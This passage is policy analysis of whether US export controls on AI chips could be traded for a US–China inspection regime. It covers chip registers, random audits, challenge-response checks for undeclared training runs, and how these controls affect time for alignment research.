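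Enforcement might be easier than it is for nuclear materials. According to Belfield, each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips can each be performed by only one to three companies. The agency could keep a register of chips and audit them at random. It could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run, and inspectors can investigate. The scheme depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips.

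Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chip controls are strong enough to bargain with, because of smuggling, more efficient algorithms and Washington's policy changes. The policy changes may matter most, since Beijing has little reason to make concessions for access that the next administration could withdraw, and it may hope that Washington will loosen the rules again without asking for anything in return. A US offer would probably also have to include better chips than the H200.

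If powerful AI arrives early, the controls still give the United States something to offer, but the two countries have little time to build trust or an inspection system. Belfield thinks such institutions could take years or decades to build. If developers spend none of their lead, controls that raise the chance of a 12-month pause by 5 points add 0.2 months of alignment research overall, while controls that lower it by 5 points reduce alignment research by 2.2 months. By comparison, spending half of a four-month increase in the lead adds 4 months. How developers use the lead therefore matters more than the dispute about trust, unless the pause would last for years or the controls change the chance of a pause by much more than 5 points.

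If powerful AI arrives late, there is time to build the institutions, but access to American chips may no longer be worth much to China. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". The distrust could remain after the controls stop giving Washington leverage. In that case Washington would do better to trade the controls for an inspection system while China still needs the chips.
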